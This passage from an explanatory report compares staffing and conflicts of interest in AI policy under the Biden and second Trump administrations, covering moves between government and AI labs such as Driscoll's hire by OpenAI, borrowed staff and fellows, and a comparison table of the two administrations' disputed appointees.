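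In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months before. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll would advise the company's government and business partners on using AI for national security. The time between his two jobs was about as short as Kelly's between the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Driscoll's case may raise a sharper question about purchasing, because in office he had pushed for the military to buy commercial software, which OpenAI sells. There is no public evidence that he favoured the company.

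Driscoll brings the number of former Trump officials at OpenAI to at least four. The Revolving Door Project's August 2026 list has 22 former Biden officials there, but the counts are not comparable because the group searched systematically for people from an administration that had ended, while the October report mentioned some recent hires from one still in office. The number of former Trump officials at OpenAI will probably rise as more leave the administration.

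Access to government is a better explanation for these hires than for the recruitment of Biden's staff, because Huang's and Lind's former colleagues may still be in office. Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security told the Chinese agency that companies knew how many tools the administration had to affect their business, including contracts and export controls. Her think tank's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, is one of Anthropic's trustees, but the company's experience in 2026 supports her point. Access is a less convincing reason for hiring Driscoll, who had reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

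### Do Trump's agencies still use borrowed staff and fellows?

Buchanan says Trump has also used the IPA to hire AI experts. Without a complete list of assignments, nobody can compare the totals. NIST's careers page for the renamed institute advertises jobs with federal benefits for engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cybersecurity and biology. The benefits suggest that the institute recruits at least some of them as ordinary federal employees, but it may also take people on loan.

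It is unclear whether Horizon fellows still work in Trump's agencies. Horizon offered placements in the executive branch to its 2027 group, so it evidently expects some agencies to accept them. Other agencies may do so even though the Defense Department has publicly attacked effective altruism on X.

### How do the two administrations compare?

| | Biden | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
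| Where the most disputed staff came from | CSET, safety research and a frontier lab | Venture capital and technology companies |
| Who paid them | Mostly the government, which also reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan; Schmidt's philanthropy supported some OSTP staff | Government salaries for most; special employees could keep outside pay |
| Main financial concern | A donor's shares in Anthropic | Officials' own investments and their former firms' |
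| Views they brought | Concern about severe AI risks and China's access to chips | Light regulation and limits on state AI laws |
| Where they went | Universities, think tanks, Anthropic and OpenAI | The president's advisory council, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The table covers only the officials who attract criticism. Both administrations also employed many career civil servants and policy staff with none of these ties. Both presidents drew the criticised officials from small circles of people who already knew each other. Both hired people whose previous employers relied on private money, and both lost some of those people to the same two labs.

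The biggest difference is that Sacks had a financial interest of his own, large enough to need a waiver, while critics of Biden have to trace money from Moskovitz through a grantmaker and a think tank to an official who may never have met him. Trump's disputed officials also held more senior posts. Sacks led AI policy for the whole White House, while the people from CSET mostly worked on national security, under a president and senior aides from outside their network.

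The risk from Trump's appointees is also different. An investor in AI companies can gain from weak rules, government contracts or restrictions on a competitor. A philanthropist worried about catastrophe is more likely to want strict rules, even if he owns shares in a lab. These motives can lead to opposite policies, so evidence that one group influenced an administration does little to show whether the other did.

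Sacks's conflict was at least easier to see, because ethics rules made him disclose his investments and the White House had to put its waivers in writing. The same rules do not require officials to report who funded a former employer, so the looser ties under Biden became known mainly through published grants, news reporting and, in Buchanan's case, a public records request.
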